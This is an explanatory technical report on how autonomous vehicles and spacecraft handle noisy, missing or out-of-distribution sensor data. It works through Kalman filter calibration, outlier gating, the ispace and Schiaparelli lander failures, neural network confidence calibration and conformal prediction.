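# How autonomous systems act safely on incomplete data: default actions, information gathering and calibration

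## The problem of acting before the data are complete

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions from sensor data, with no person steering it from moment to moment. Robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and many spacecraft are examples. A program called the controller turns sensor readings into commands for brakes, motors or thrusters. It almost never has every relevant fact, because sensors are inexact, other objects block the view, and the machine sometimes meets a situation nobody prepared it for. Waiting for better data is rarely harmless, since a car keeps moving and a drone drains its battery in the meantime. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they also sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that some were answered late, which added to the congestion, according to Waymo's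 *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

### The control loop and its gaps

A controller works in a loop of five steps. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) take readings. The controller uses them to estimate the present state of the world: the vehicle's position, its speed and what is nearby. It predicts how that state will change over the next few seconds, chooses an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of the available ones, and sends it to the brakes, steering or motors, which carry it out. The action changes the scene, and the loop starts again with new readings, typically many times a second. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) quotes a coarser description from the car safety standard ISO 26262, which defines a system as parts that connect at least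 a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In this description, the controller does the estimating, predicting and deciding.

An error early in the loop carries into later stages, but it does not always affect the outcome. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) examines how uncertainty about an obstacle's position affects an autonomous vehicle's planner. The method represents the obstacle probabilistically, samples plausible versions of the scene and computes the planning cost in each. The output is a single number, the expected reduction in planning cost from resolving the uncertainty, which approximates what decision theorists call the value of information. If a car cannot tell whether an object on the pavement is a bin or a postbox, but would drive past either in the same way, resolving the uncertainty has no value.

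Noise is the most familiar gap in the data. A sensor that measures the distance to the same wall ten times returns ten slightly different numbers, and the controller has to infer the true distance from them. In a dropout, the reading never arrives, for example because low sun blinds a camera or a radio link fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco power cut took down cellular networks as well as traffic lights. This put the link between vehicles and remote staff at risk. Delayed data are intact but out of date. By the time the software has processed a camera frame, the car and everything around it have moved, and the brakes then take more time to act.

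Hidden areas are harder to deal with, because every sensor can work perfectly and still provide no data about them. A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is a well-documented case. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, passing a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last vehicle in the queue, walked to the front of it and ran across through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica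 elementary school* (2026) reports the company's claim that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB account confirms that the car braked but gives no speed at impact.

The car did not detect the child until very late, but it had other relevant data. When the road-safety regulator NHTSA (2026) opened its own investigation, it noted that the crash happened at drop-off time within two blocks of a school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Those facts could not show whether a child was in a particular gap between two cars, but they made it far more likely than on an empty road at midnight. When the NTSB released its account, it had not settled whether they should have made the car drive more slowly.

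Conditions absent from the training data cause a different problem. Most modern vehicles and robots interpret their readings with machine learning models, which engineers fit to large collections of past examples. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) starts from a well-known weakness of such models: they can behave erratically on inputs unlike their training examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A model may misread these inputs even when every reading arrives on time and free of noise. Rare weather is an obvious source of such inputs, but it can also stop a vehicle that perceives everything correctly and has no passable road. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several robotaxis that could not get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams, after which Waymo suspended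 service for a time. The robotaxis may have misread the conditions, or they may have perceived them correctly and had no passable road.

### Ignorance and randomness

More data would reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Researchers therefore distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself. For driving, *UECP* (2026) classifies sensor noise, environmental variability and measurement error as aleatoric, and limited data or gaps in coverage as epistemic.

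Budd (2025), in *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, gives an example of both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A robot moves along a line, and the position it reaches after a given action follows a bell curve. At first the robot's model contains neither the mean nor the spread of that curve. This uncertainty is epistemic because repeated trials would reduce it. Even with a perfect model of the curve, the robot could not predict exactly where its next move would end, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. A range sensor behaves similarly. Averaging many readings of a stationary object gives an increasingly precise estimate of its distance, but each new reading still varies as much as the first.

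The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Budd says it is often a modelling choice that depends on what the designers think they can reduce in practice. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that a richer model may resolve what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise. For example, a model that tracks only positions treats the moment when a pedestrian steps off the kerb as random, but a model that also tracks gaze and gait can partly predict it. However, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that extra input dimensions lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more examples.

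Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as reducible, meaning that enough data would remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this definition with a counterexample. An unknown quantity has two equally likely values and can be observed only under one condition, which the training data never include. A million more training examples would leave the uncertainty at log 2, the same as for a fair coin toss, but one observation under the missing condition would remove all of it. Whether uncertainty can be reduced therefore depends on which data the system can acquire. The paper distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more samples of the same kind would remove from the kind that only data from a different source would remove.

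This refinement is the useful one for a controller. A car facing a parked van can take a thousand more frames from the same angle and learn nothing about the space behind it, while a single frame from two metres further left may show what is there. The label "epistemic" means that an answer exists, but it does not indicate whether the vehicle can get the answer in time or what it would have to give up to do so.

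### Three responses

When data are missing, a controller can act on its best estimate. It either treats the state it estimates to be most probable as true or weights the possible states by their probabilities. This is fast and usually right, but it works badly when an improbable state is also very harmful.

An autonomous system with incomplete data can gather more information before acting by slowing down, moving to a better viewpoint, pointing a sensor elsewhere or asking a person. This takes time and may not produce an answer.

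The system can instead take the default action, which its designers choose in advance for occasions when it cannot justify anything better. Switching to this action is called the fallback. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) gives two typical examples: a drone landing on an empty flat roof and a vehicle parking on a vacant road shoulder. The safety of these actions depends on the roof being empty and flat and the shoulder being vacant. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) warns of a drone with limited sensing landing on a busy road, where the fallback creates a hazard that the original flight did not have.

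Budd calls planning methods resilient if they aim for the best expected performance across everything the robot considers possible, robust if they aim for the best worst case, and adaptive if they change the robot's behaviour as data come in. A default action is closest to a robust method. Its designers want an acceptable result whatever the truth turns out to be, and accept that the action will usually be slower or more disruptive than what the vehicle could have done.

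A default action is easy to confuse with a default assumption, but the difference matters in practice. A default assumption fills in a missing value. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) says that people routinely draw conclusions by assuming the world is normal and as expected, and that this is the best they can do with incomplete information. New facts can overturn these conclusions, which never happens in classical logic. Databases use a strict form of the same habit, the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that does not follow from the stored facts as false.

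A vehicle could assume by default that every patch of road without a detected object is empty. The controller would then have a complete map to plan from, but no later step could distinguish the patches that the sensors saw to be clear from those they never saw. A default action leaves the gap in the map and changes the vehicle's behaviour instead. If the sensors cannot see behind a van, that space stays marked as unknown and the vehicle stops short of it. This delays the vehicle every time, even when the space is empty, whereas the assumption causes harm only when it is wrong.

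Designers cannot avoid default assumptions entirely, because a car that treated every unseen patch as occupied would never set off. But they can keep assumed values separate from measured ones, so that the decision step can take the difference into account.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Some machines have an obvious default action. Many lawnmowers have a bar that the user must hold down, and the blade stops when the user lets go for any reason. Engineers call this design fail-safe, which means that the machine goes to a harmless state when something fails. A ventilator in an operating theatre, by contrast, is dangerous if it switches off, so the hospital keeps batteries and generators ready for a power cut. Equipment like this has to be fail-operational, which means that it keeps working through the fault.

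Usage of "fail-operational" varies, and some publications apply it to a system that keeps running only until it has reached a safe stop. Stolte and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to clear this up. They call a system's state safe when it poses no unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability and severity of harm. A fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined condition to stay safe. A fail-operational system keeps its function with at least normal performance. A fail-degraded system falls between the two because it stays safe and keeps working, but less well. For example, a car engine's limp-home mode lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed.

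Stolte and colleagues give the example of an electronic steering system in which two motors turn the wheels. If motor A develops a fault, it drops to zero torque, so motor A on its own is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply the full required torque alone, and fail-degraded if B can supply only part of it, but enough to drive safely. Each label applies to a particular part and a particular set of faults, and they caution against applying the labels to a whole system unless its designers know every combination of faults that can occur.

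A moving car needs both properties. Its harmless state, if it has one, is standing still in a suitable place, but it has to steer and brake to get there, so it can fail safe only if some of its parts keep working. Standing still doesn't guarantee safety either. The condition a vehicle reaches after abandoning a trip may carry more risk than society accepts, according to the same taxonomy, and other road users may have to adapt to it. No driver is present to make that condition safer. According to the NTSB account, Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which means that the system must manage failures and make a safe stop by itself within its permitted area.

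The taxonomy covers faults, and it applies only if the designers have already specified the system sufficiently and accounted for its technical limits. When data are incomplete, that condition is often not met, even without a fault. The NTSB's preliminary account of the Santa Monica collision gives no indication of a broken part. A controller that fell back only when a component failed would not have fallen back in that collision. The trigger for a default action therefore also has to depend on what information the controller lacks.

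### The running example

The rest of this report returns to one example. A delivery vehicle is approaching a pedestrian crossing, and a parked van hides part of the crossing. The vehicle can drive on, slow down to get a better view past the van, or stop.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed towards the crossing | 8 m/s |
| Deceleration when braking | 4 m/s² |
| Delay before the brakes take effect | 0.5 s |
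| Standard deviation of the range sensor | 0.5 m |
| Chance that a person stands behind the van | 2% |
| Cost of a collision | 1,000 units |
| Cost of stopping | 5 units |
| Cost of a slow look | 1 unit |

The speed is close to that of the car in Santa Monica, which was travelling at 17 mph (about 7.6 m/s). The standard deviation measures the scatter of the sensor's readings. If its errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings fall within half a metre of the true distance. The 2% is the vehicle's belief, the probability it assigns to a person being in the hidden space given its data so far. The costs are invented, and only their proportions matter. The example also makes the harsh assumption that driving on while a person stands behind the van always ends in a collision. An empty space is by far the most probable state, so a controller that treated its best guess as certain would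 drive on every time.

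## Fitting the sensor model to a noisy stream

Before the delivery vehicle decides what to do at the crossing, it has to work out how far away the parked van is. The range sensor measures this distance with noise of about 0.5 m. The vehicle can also estimate the distance from its own motion. If the van was 24 m ahead half a second ago and the vehicle travels at 8 m/s, the van should be 20 m ahead now. The Kalman filter, an algorithm Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It also calculates the uncertainty of the result, and the later steps of the control loop depend on that number being right.

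### One cycle of the filter

The filter works with variances, the squares of standard deviations, because the variances of independent errors add. The sensor's variance, R, is 0.5² = 0.25. The motion model also has a variance, Q, because the vehicle never covers exactly 4 m between readings. In this example, Q is 0.5625, which is a standard deviation of 0.75 m per half-second step. The previous cycle left an estimate of 24 m with a variance of 0.1875, and the sensor now returns 20.8 m.

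| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the distance | 24 − 8 × 0.5 | 20 m |
| Predict its variance | P = 0.1875 + Q | 0.75 |
| Compare: the innovation | 20.8 − 20 | 0.8 m |
| Variance of the innovation | S = P + R | 1.00 |
| Weight: the gain | K = P / S | 0.75 |
| Update the distance | 20 + K × 0.8 | 20.6 m |
| Update its variance | (1 − K) × P | 0.1875 |

The innovation is the difference between the reading and the prediction. Both contain error, so the innovation's variance S is the sum of their variances. The gain K is the prediction's variance divided by S. Here the prediction is less certain than the reading and K is 0.75, so the estimate moves three-quarters of the way from the prediction to the reading. The new standard deviation is 0.43 m, which is lower than the sensor's own.

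The final variance equals the variance at the start of the cycle, so the filter has settled, and P, S and K will stay the same as long as readings keep arriving. The variances in the table depend only on Q and R, not on the sensor's readings. If those settings are wrong, a basic filter will keep reporting 0.43 m however badly the readings disagree with its predictions.

### Wrong settings

If R is too small, the gain is too high and the estimate fluctuates with the noise. If R is too large, the gain falls towards zero and the readings hardly affect the estimate. *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025), a paper on camera-based tracking, describes a fixed R as a choice between overconfident updates and lost information. Errors in Q have the opposite effect. If Q is too small, the filter relies too heavily on its motion model, and the estimate drifts from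 the truth while its stated variance stays low. If Q is too large, the estimate follows the noise.

Suppose rain doubles the sensor's scatter to 1 m, so the true R is 1 while the filter still uses 0.25. The gain stays at 0.75, and the standard deviation of the actual error rises to 0.80 m. The filter still reports 0.43 m, so a planner that uses a margin of two standard deviations would leave about half the room it needs.

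### Testing calibration without the true answer

The true distance is unknown on the road, but the innovation is available in every cycle, and the filter has already predicted its typical size. Pezzella, Cimorelli and colleagues (2026) give the test for a single sensor in *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin*. If the settings are right, the squared innovation divided by S averages 1. The filter is overconfident if the average is above 1 and underconfident if it is below 1.

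The individual scores should also follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. About 32% should exceed 1, 5% should exceed 3.84 and 0.1% should exceed 10.83. An average near 1 with far too many scores above 10 would suggest a sensor that is usually precise but occasionally makes large errors.

In the rain example, the average score rises to 2.2. A well-calibrated filter's average over 100 readings would fall between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of runs, so 50 seconds of data would be enough to reveal the fault. The average can still hide a fault that comes and goes. In a study of 37 years of daily inflow to an Italian reservoir, Pezzella and colleagues checked high flows separately because errors at those flows can be hidden in figures for the whole record. A filter that is too cautious in dry weather and overconfident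 in floods may average exactly 1. For the same reason, a vehicle's engineers would want separate averages for dry roads and rain.

### Re-estimating the noise during operation

The same innovations can be used to correct the settings. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* (2015) traces this idea to Kailath and Mehra. Kailath showed in 1970 that the innovations of an optimal filter have zero mean and are uncorrelated from one step to the next, and Mehra used this property from 1970 onwards to estimate unknown variances. The methods that grew from this work are called innovation-based adaptive filtering.

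The simplest version is covariance matching. S should equal P + R, so the filter averages the squared innovations over a recent window, subtracts P and uses the remainder as its new R. In the rain example this gives 2.2 − 0.75 = 1.45. The true value is 1, and the estimate is too high because the filter's P was too low. The sensor is noisier than the filter assumed, which makes the true variance of the prediction 1.2. Running the filter with the new R and repeating the calculation gives 0.87, then 1.05, and further rounds approach 1.

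Now suppose the sensor is fine and the motion model is wrong. Wet leaves make the wheels slip, and the distance covered per step varies with a standard deviation of 1.3 m instead of 0.75 m. The average score is again 2.2, and covariance matching gives the same R of 1.45. But the true value is still 0.25, so the correction reduces the sensor's weight just when the sensor is the better source. The size of an innovation can show that the prediction and the reading disagree by more than they should, but not which of the two is responsible.

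The correlation between successive innovations helps to separate the two causes. A noisy reading pulls the estimate too far to one side, so the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign. In the rain example, the correlation is −0.20. The update only partly corrects a motion error, so the next innovation tends to have the same sign, and with slipping wheels the correlation is +0.14. Mehra's method relies on such correlations, but they are weak. Distinguishing +0.14 from zero with reasonable confidence takes more than 200 readings, or nearly two minutes at two readings a second, and the rain may have stopped by then.

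The correlation test can also miss errors. The 2015 introduction notes that the gain can be correct even when R and Q are both far from their true values. If an engineer sets both four times too high, K is still 0.75 and the innovations are still uncorrelated. The error shows up only in the test of their size, where the average score falls to 0.25, so a filter needs both tests.

The problem gets harder with more variables. According to *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026), Mehra's method can recover at most n × m unknown entries in Q, where n is the number of state variables and m is the number of measurements. A filter that tracks position and velocity in two dimensions from position readings has four state variables and two measurements, so the limit is eight. Its full Q has ten distinct entries, so engineers must fix at least two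 of them by assumption.

*A geometric perspective of state estimation using Kalman filters* (2025) observes that engineers can often determine the sensor noise, R, reliably in advance, while the process noise, Q, is harder to determine. This favours measuring R on a test bench and adapting only Q, which works until rain or glare changes R. Another approach, listed in *Physics constrained learning of stochastic characteristics* (2025), runs several filters with different settings in parallel and shifts probability towards whichever fits the stream best.

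All these methods also assume that model errors are independent from step to step, but a steady headwind or an unmapped slope violates this assumption. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (Almuhaihi and Bernstein, 2026) presents a filter for this case. When the sensor noise is independent over time, the innovations are uncorrelated if and only if the model errors are. The filter therefore adds a model of the persistent disturbance and adjusts it until the innovations are uncorrelated.

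#### Rules that run away

Adaptive rules can fail in ways that a fixed filter cannot. Pezzella and colleagues found two faults in the scheme they started from. The first was that its rule for Q counted uncertainty carried over from earlier steps as new. In the running example, the rule would estimate Q as 0.75, the whole of P, when the true value is 0.5625. The inflated Q then increases the next P, and they prove that Q cannot settle at any finite value under this rule. Subtracting the carried-over uncertainty (0.1875 here) removes the drift, and the corrected estimate stops changing only when the average score is 1.

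The second fault was that the scheme could raise R but never lower it. Whenever a score exceeded 1, the scheme multiplied R by that score, up to a cap. A perfectly calibrated filter scores above 1 about 32% of the time, so R would keep rising even when the filter was calibrated. In the paper's experiments, R rose by several orders of magnitude within a few tens of steps, which drove the gain to zero and stopped the filter from using its readings. The paper drops this correction and keeps a rule that can raise or lower R.

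#### A measured gain

In *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation*, Versano and Klein (2026) left the filter's equations unchanged and trained two small neural networks to supply its noise settings. One estimates Q from a second of accelerometer and gyroscope data, and the other estimates R from a second of satellite positions. The filter is a variant for curved, non-linear motion and tracks 15 quantities. Versano and Klein trained the networks entirely in simulation, where they could set the true noise level, and then tested on 160 minutes of recordings from an off-road vehicle, a passenger car and a mobile robot.

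Position accuracy improved by 22.7% on average over the same filter with fixed settings, and by 12.7% over a filter with classical innovation-based adaptation. The two figures suggest that classical adaptation alone, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic, achieves about half of the total gain. The simulated position errors were independent bell-curve noise with standard deviations between 1.5 and 3 m. Satellite signals reflected off buildings can produce larger errors that persist for many seconds, and the training included nothing like them. The percentages also measure only accuracy, and a filter with small average errors can still misstate how large its errors are.

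### Missing and late readings

A dropout is the easiest gap for a Kalman filter to handle. The filter skips the update and keeps the prediction, and the variance grows by Q at every step. If the vehicle misses three readings in a row, P rises from 0.75 to 2.44 by the time the fourth arrives. The stated standard deviation is then 1.56 m and the gain is 0.91, so the filter moves its estimate 91% of the way from the prediction to the new reading. Pezzella and colleagues, whose record lacked nearly 10% of its daily values, used this method and also paused the adaptation of R and Q during gaps, because the adaptation needs innovations and a missing reading produces none.

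Late readings need a timestamp so that the controller can compare each one with its estimate for the moment the sensor took it. The controller corrects that past estimate and applies the vehicle's motion since that moment to update its current estimate. At 8 m/s, treating a reading that is a quarter of a second old as current introduces an error of 2 m. Because the vehicle is approaching the van, every stale reading overstates the remaining distance.

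The innovation test does not detect this delay while the speed is steady. Each reading is 2 m too long, so the estimate and the next prediction settle 2 m too long as well, and the innovations look normal. The delay shows up only when the vehicle brakes and the offset changes. The test also misses the constant error from a sensor mounted in the wrong place. Scores that average 1 are evidence that the filter is consistent with its own readings, but detecting a constant error in those readings requires an outside reference.

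### The outlier gate

Some readings are so far off that averaging them in would do harm, for instance when a laser pulse bounces off spray. Most tracking systems therefore apply a gate before the update, discarding any reading whose score exceeds a limit. Designers often set the limit by choosing how often a well-calibrated filter may reject a good reading. If they choose one good reading in a thousand, the chi-square distribution gives a limit of 10.83.

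In the running example P is 0.75 and R is 0.25, so S is 1. If the sensor returns 16.5 m when the prediction is 20 m, the innovation is 3.5 m in size and the score is 3.5² / 1 = 12.25. The filter rejects the reading and continues as if it had never arrived.

Gating interferes with the calibration test because the gate removes the large innovations that would reveal a noisy sensor. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the size of the effect. For two-dimensional readings and a gate that admits 95% of good ones, the accepted scores average 1.685 instead of 2, even if every setting in the filter is correct. When two candidate readings fall inside the gate and the tracker picks the nearer one, the average drops to 0.91.

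Rejecting the readings with the highest scores lowers the average score of the rest, so an adaptive filter that learns only from accepted readings will underestimate its sensor's noise variance, R. In Or's simulation of 1,200 tracking runs, such a filter settled on an R of about 0.80 times the true value. A smaller R makes the gate tighter, and the share of steps with an accepted reading fell from 93.6% to 91.0%. Dividing each score by the expected shrinkage brought the learned R to 1.04 times the true value. The correction also lowered the average position error, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the improvement in tracking is less well established than the improvement in R. With the loose limit of 10.83 in one dimension, the shrinkage is only about 1%.

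### When the rejected reading is right

Suppose instead that there was no spray. The van's driver has let down a 3.5 m loading ramp, so the nearest part of the van really is 16.5 m away. Every later reading will also be 3.5 m shorter than the filter predicts.

With the settings used so far, the filter recovers quickly. It treats the rejected reading as missing, so P grows to 1.31 and S to 1.56. The next reading scores 7.84, which is under the limit, and the estimate moves most of the way to the ramp. This recovery depends entirely on P growing after a rejection. Some implementations save computing time by fixing the gain once it has settled. If a gated filter fixes S as well, every reading scores 12.25 and the filter rejects correct readings indefinitely.

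Too small a Q leads to nearly the same result. If the designers had set Q to 0.01, the filter would have settled at a P of about 0.055, and the first reading of the ramp would have scored about 40. Because P would then grow by only 0.01 per rejection, the filter would discard 83 correct readings over more than 40 seconds. At 8 m/s, the vehicle would travel over 300 m in that time, while the filter's stated uncertainty stayed below one metre.

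The simplest remedy is to count consecutive rejections. If good readings fail the gate independently one time in a thousand, three in a row fail by chance once in a billion, so after the third rejection the controller should stop treating the failures as chance. In the example, three readings take 1.5 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 12 m, which is a reason to use a faster sensor or to slow down after the first rejection. The count does not identify the cause, since mud on the sensor could produce the same run of rejections as the ramp.

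The controller then has to widen its uncertainty so that the reading passes. It can raise P, which is correct if the world has changed, or R, which is correct if the sensor has degraded. Raising P to 12 gives an S of 12.25, so the 3.5 m innovation scores exactly 1. The gain is 0.98, and the estimate jumps 3.4 m to the ramp. Raising R to 11.5 gives the same S and the same score, but the gain is 0.06 and the estimate moves by 0.2 m.

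*Online Inertia Tensor Identification for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft via Augmented UKF* (2026) takes the second course, adding to R when an innovation exceeds its predicted size, because lighting and occlusion make its camera measurements unreliable. It recalculates the addition for each reading, so the additions do not accumulate as they did in the scheme that Pezzella and colleagues repaired. *CAR-EnKF* (2026) enlarges S directly and ties the enlargement to a running average of the scores, so a single odd reading changes little. Both methods give surprising readings less weight, which would be the wrong response in front of the ramp.

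A second sensor can help determine whether the range reading or the prediction is right. Suppose a camera puts the nearest part of the van at 17 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. On the same test, its 0.5 m difference from the range reading scores 0.2, while its 3 m difference from the prediction scores 5.1. The evidence favours the ramp, unless the same cause has produced errors in both sensors.

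### Two landers

ispace, a Japanese company, lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 to a gate of this kind. According to the company's own inquiry, ispace (2023), the lander flew over a cliff about 3 km high, the rim of a crater, on the way to its landing site. The ground dropped away and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, notes that the laser rangefinder was reporting the change correctly. The onboard software compared the measurement with its own estimate, found a larger gap than its designers had allowed for, classed the reading as a sensor fault and shut out the altimeter's data from then on.

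The lander completed its braking as planned and slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its software estimated its altitude as zero, but it was about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. The designers had added the filter as a safeguard against a faulty altimeter. They had changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021. ispace concluded that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route, so the filter's limit had been calibrated for terrain that the lander did not fly over.

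Schiaparelli, a Mars lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), failed in the opposite way on 19 October 2016, when its software kept a bad reading. According to the official inquiry, Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, the craft swung faster than its gyroscope could measure as the parachute inflated. The gyroscope saturated, meaning that it returned its maximum value and raised a flag. While the flag was up, the navigation software treated that maximum as the true rotation rate and kept adding it up to estimate the lander's orientation. The project's engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. The estimated orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

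The radar altimeter came on later and worked properly. It measures distance along the craft's axis, so the software multiplied each range by the cosine of the craft's tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, which turned a height of several kilometres into a large negative number. A consistency check between the radar and the motion sensors then failed for more than five seconds. The software used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible, and combined the correct ranges with the wrong orientation.

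Because the calculated altitude was below ground, the software released the parachute. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds, whereas ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned duration as 30 seconds. The lander fell from 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

In both descents the software detected the discrepancy, but its rule for deciding which data were wrong failed. ispace's software treated the altimeter as faulty and never used its readings again. Schiaparelli's software had a time limit after which it used the radar again, much like a counter of consecutive rejections. But its designers had assumed that any inconsistency would come from the radar, so the software never checked its estimate of the craft's orientation. Neither craft could stop and wait for instructions, as a spacecraft in orbit can in safe mode.

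The Schiaparelli inquiry board recommended checks that need no statistics, such as checking that altitude is not negative and does not change from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. The board also pointed out that the lander had the data to detect its error, because its radar would not have received echoes from the surface if the craft had been upside down. It thought the lander could have used the radar to recover its orientation relative to the vertical, and that a landing might still have been possible after the gyroscope saturated.

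## Calibrating learned predictions and noticing when they fail

A Kalman filter calculates its uncertainty from explicit assumptions about its sensor and motion model. Many of the predictions that a robotaxi acts on come from neural networks, which are models with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to examples. A network can estimate whether a shape at the kerb is a person and where that person will be in one second, with a confidence for each answer. But its design does not ensure that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

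In 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had to correct a fault of this kind after one of its empty vehicles crashed into a car in Las Vegas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) lists 270 vehicles in the recall. *Amazon zoox recall robotaxi las vegas crash software fix*, an online copy of an article from The Verge, describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction". The fault could arise when another car approached the robotaxi's lane from a driveway and then stopped.

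### Confidence and accuracy

A network that classifies images produces a score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and developers usually read these as probabilities. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector gives a shape beside the crossing a score of 4 for "person" and 1 for "no person". With two answers, only the difference between the scores matters, and a difference of 3 gives a confidence in "person" of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. If both scores doubled, the answer would stay the same but the confidence would rise to 99.8%.

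Training encourages the scores to grow in this way. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right answer, which is 0.049 at 95% and 0.0025 at 99.8%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the easiest way to reduce the penalty further is to enlarge the scores. The network still makes mistakes on new images, and it makes them with the high confidence it learned on the training images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) drew attention to the problem by showing that deep image classifiers were much more overconfident than a small network from the 1990s.

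A reliability diagram shows the mismatch. Engineers run the network on examples held out from training, group its answers by stated confidence, and plot the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. The table gives the data for such a diagram, for an invented pedestrian detector run on 1,000 held-out images.

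| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 70% | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 90% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 99% | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The most confident group matters most here. At 99% confidence, about 4 of the 400 answers should be wrong, but 40 are. A planner that multiplies the stated 1% chance of an error by the harm of a collision would underestimate the risk tenfold. The expected calibration error is a common summary of the whole diagram. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. For this detector it is 7.5 percentage points.

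Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. After training, engineers divide all the network's scores by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on held-out examples. With T = 2, the score difference of 3 becomes 1.5 and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

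Since the same T applies to every input, it can correct only overconfidence that all inputs share. Suppose a detector always reports 95% confidence but is right 95% of the time in sunshine and 75% in rain. If the held-out images come equally from both, the best T lowers the confidence to 85%, which is too low in sunshine and still too high in rain. A reliability diagram for all the images together would look perfect, because the detector is right 85% of the time overall.

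Developers can also make calibration part of training. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), who work for a robotics company, added a calibration penalty to a network that predicts whether a robot's next movement will cause a collision. In simulation, this reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of 3.5 without making the network worse at distinguishing dangerous movements from harmless ones. The complete system still failed to predict 14% of collisions, down from 21%. The abstract describes that comparison as "at matched recall", which is puzzling because recall is normally one minus the share of missed cases, and so should differ between the two results. The system doesn't rely on the network for safety. The network ranks the candidate movements, and a separate fixed check rejects any that break the robot's physical limits.

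A calibrated probability can also be nearly useless. If 2% of all parked vans near crossings hide a person, a network that outputs 2% for every van is perfectly calibrated. But it would output the same 2% at midnight as outside a school at the end of the day, when a person is far more likely to be there. The 2% in the running example could be this kind of average. Checking such a small probability also takes a lot of data. Even if 2% is correct, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 vans hides a person.

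### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, replaces the network's confidence with a margin based on its past errors. In the split version, engineers use one part of their data for training and another for measuring the errors. For example, they might accept a 10% miss rate for a network on the delivery vehicle that predicts where a visible pedestrian will be in one second.

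1. They set aside 99 recorded cases that play no part in training.
2. They run the network on each case and measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the 90th smallest error, say 0.8 m, as the margin.
5. On the road, the vehicle draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 m around each predicted position and treats the whole circle as possibly occupied.

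The general rule is to add one to the number of held-out cases, multiply by the desired coverage, and round up. With 99 held-out cases and 90% coverage, that gives 100 × 0.9 = 90. The added one stands for the new case. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

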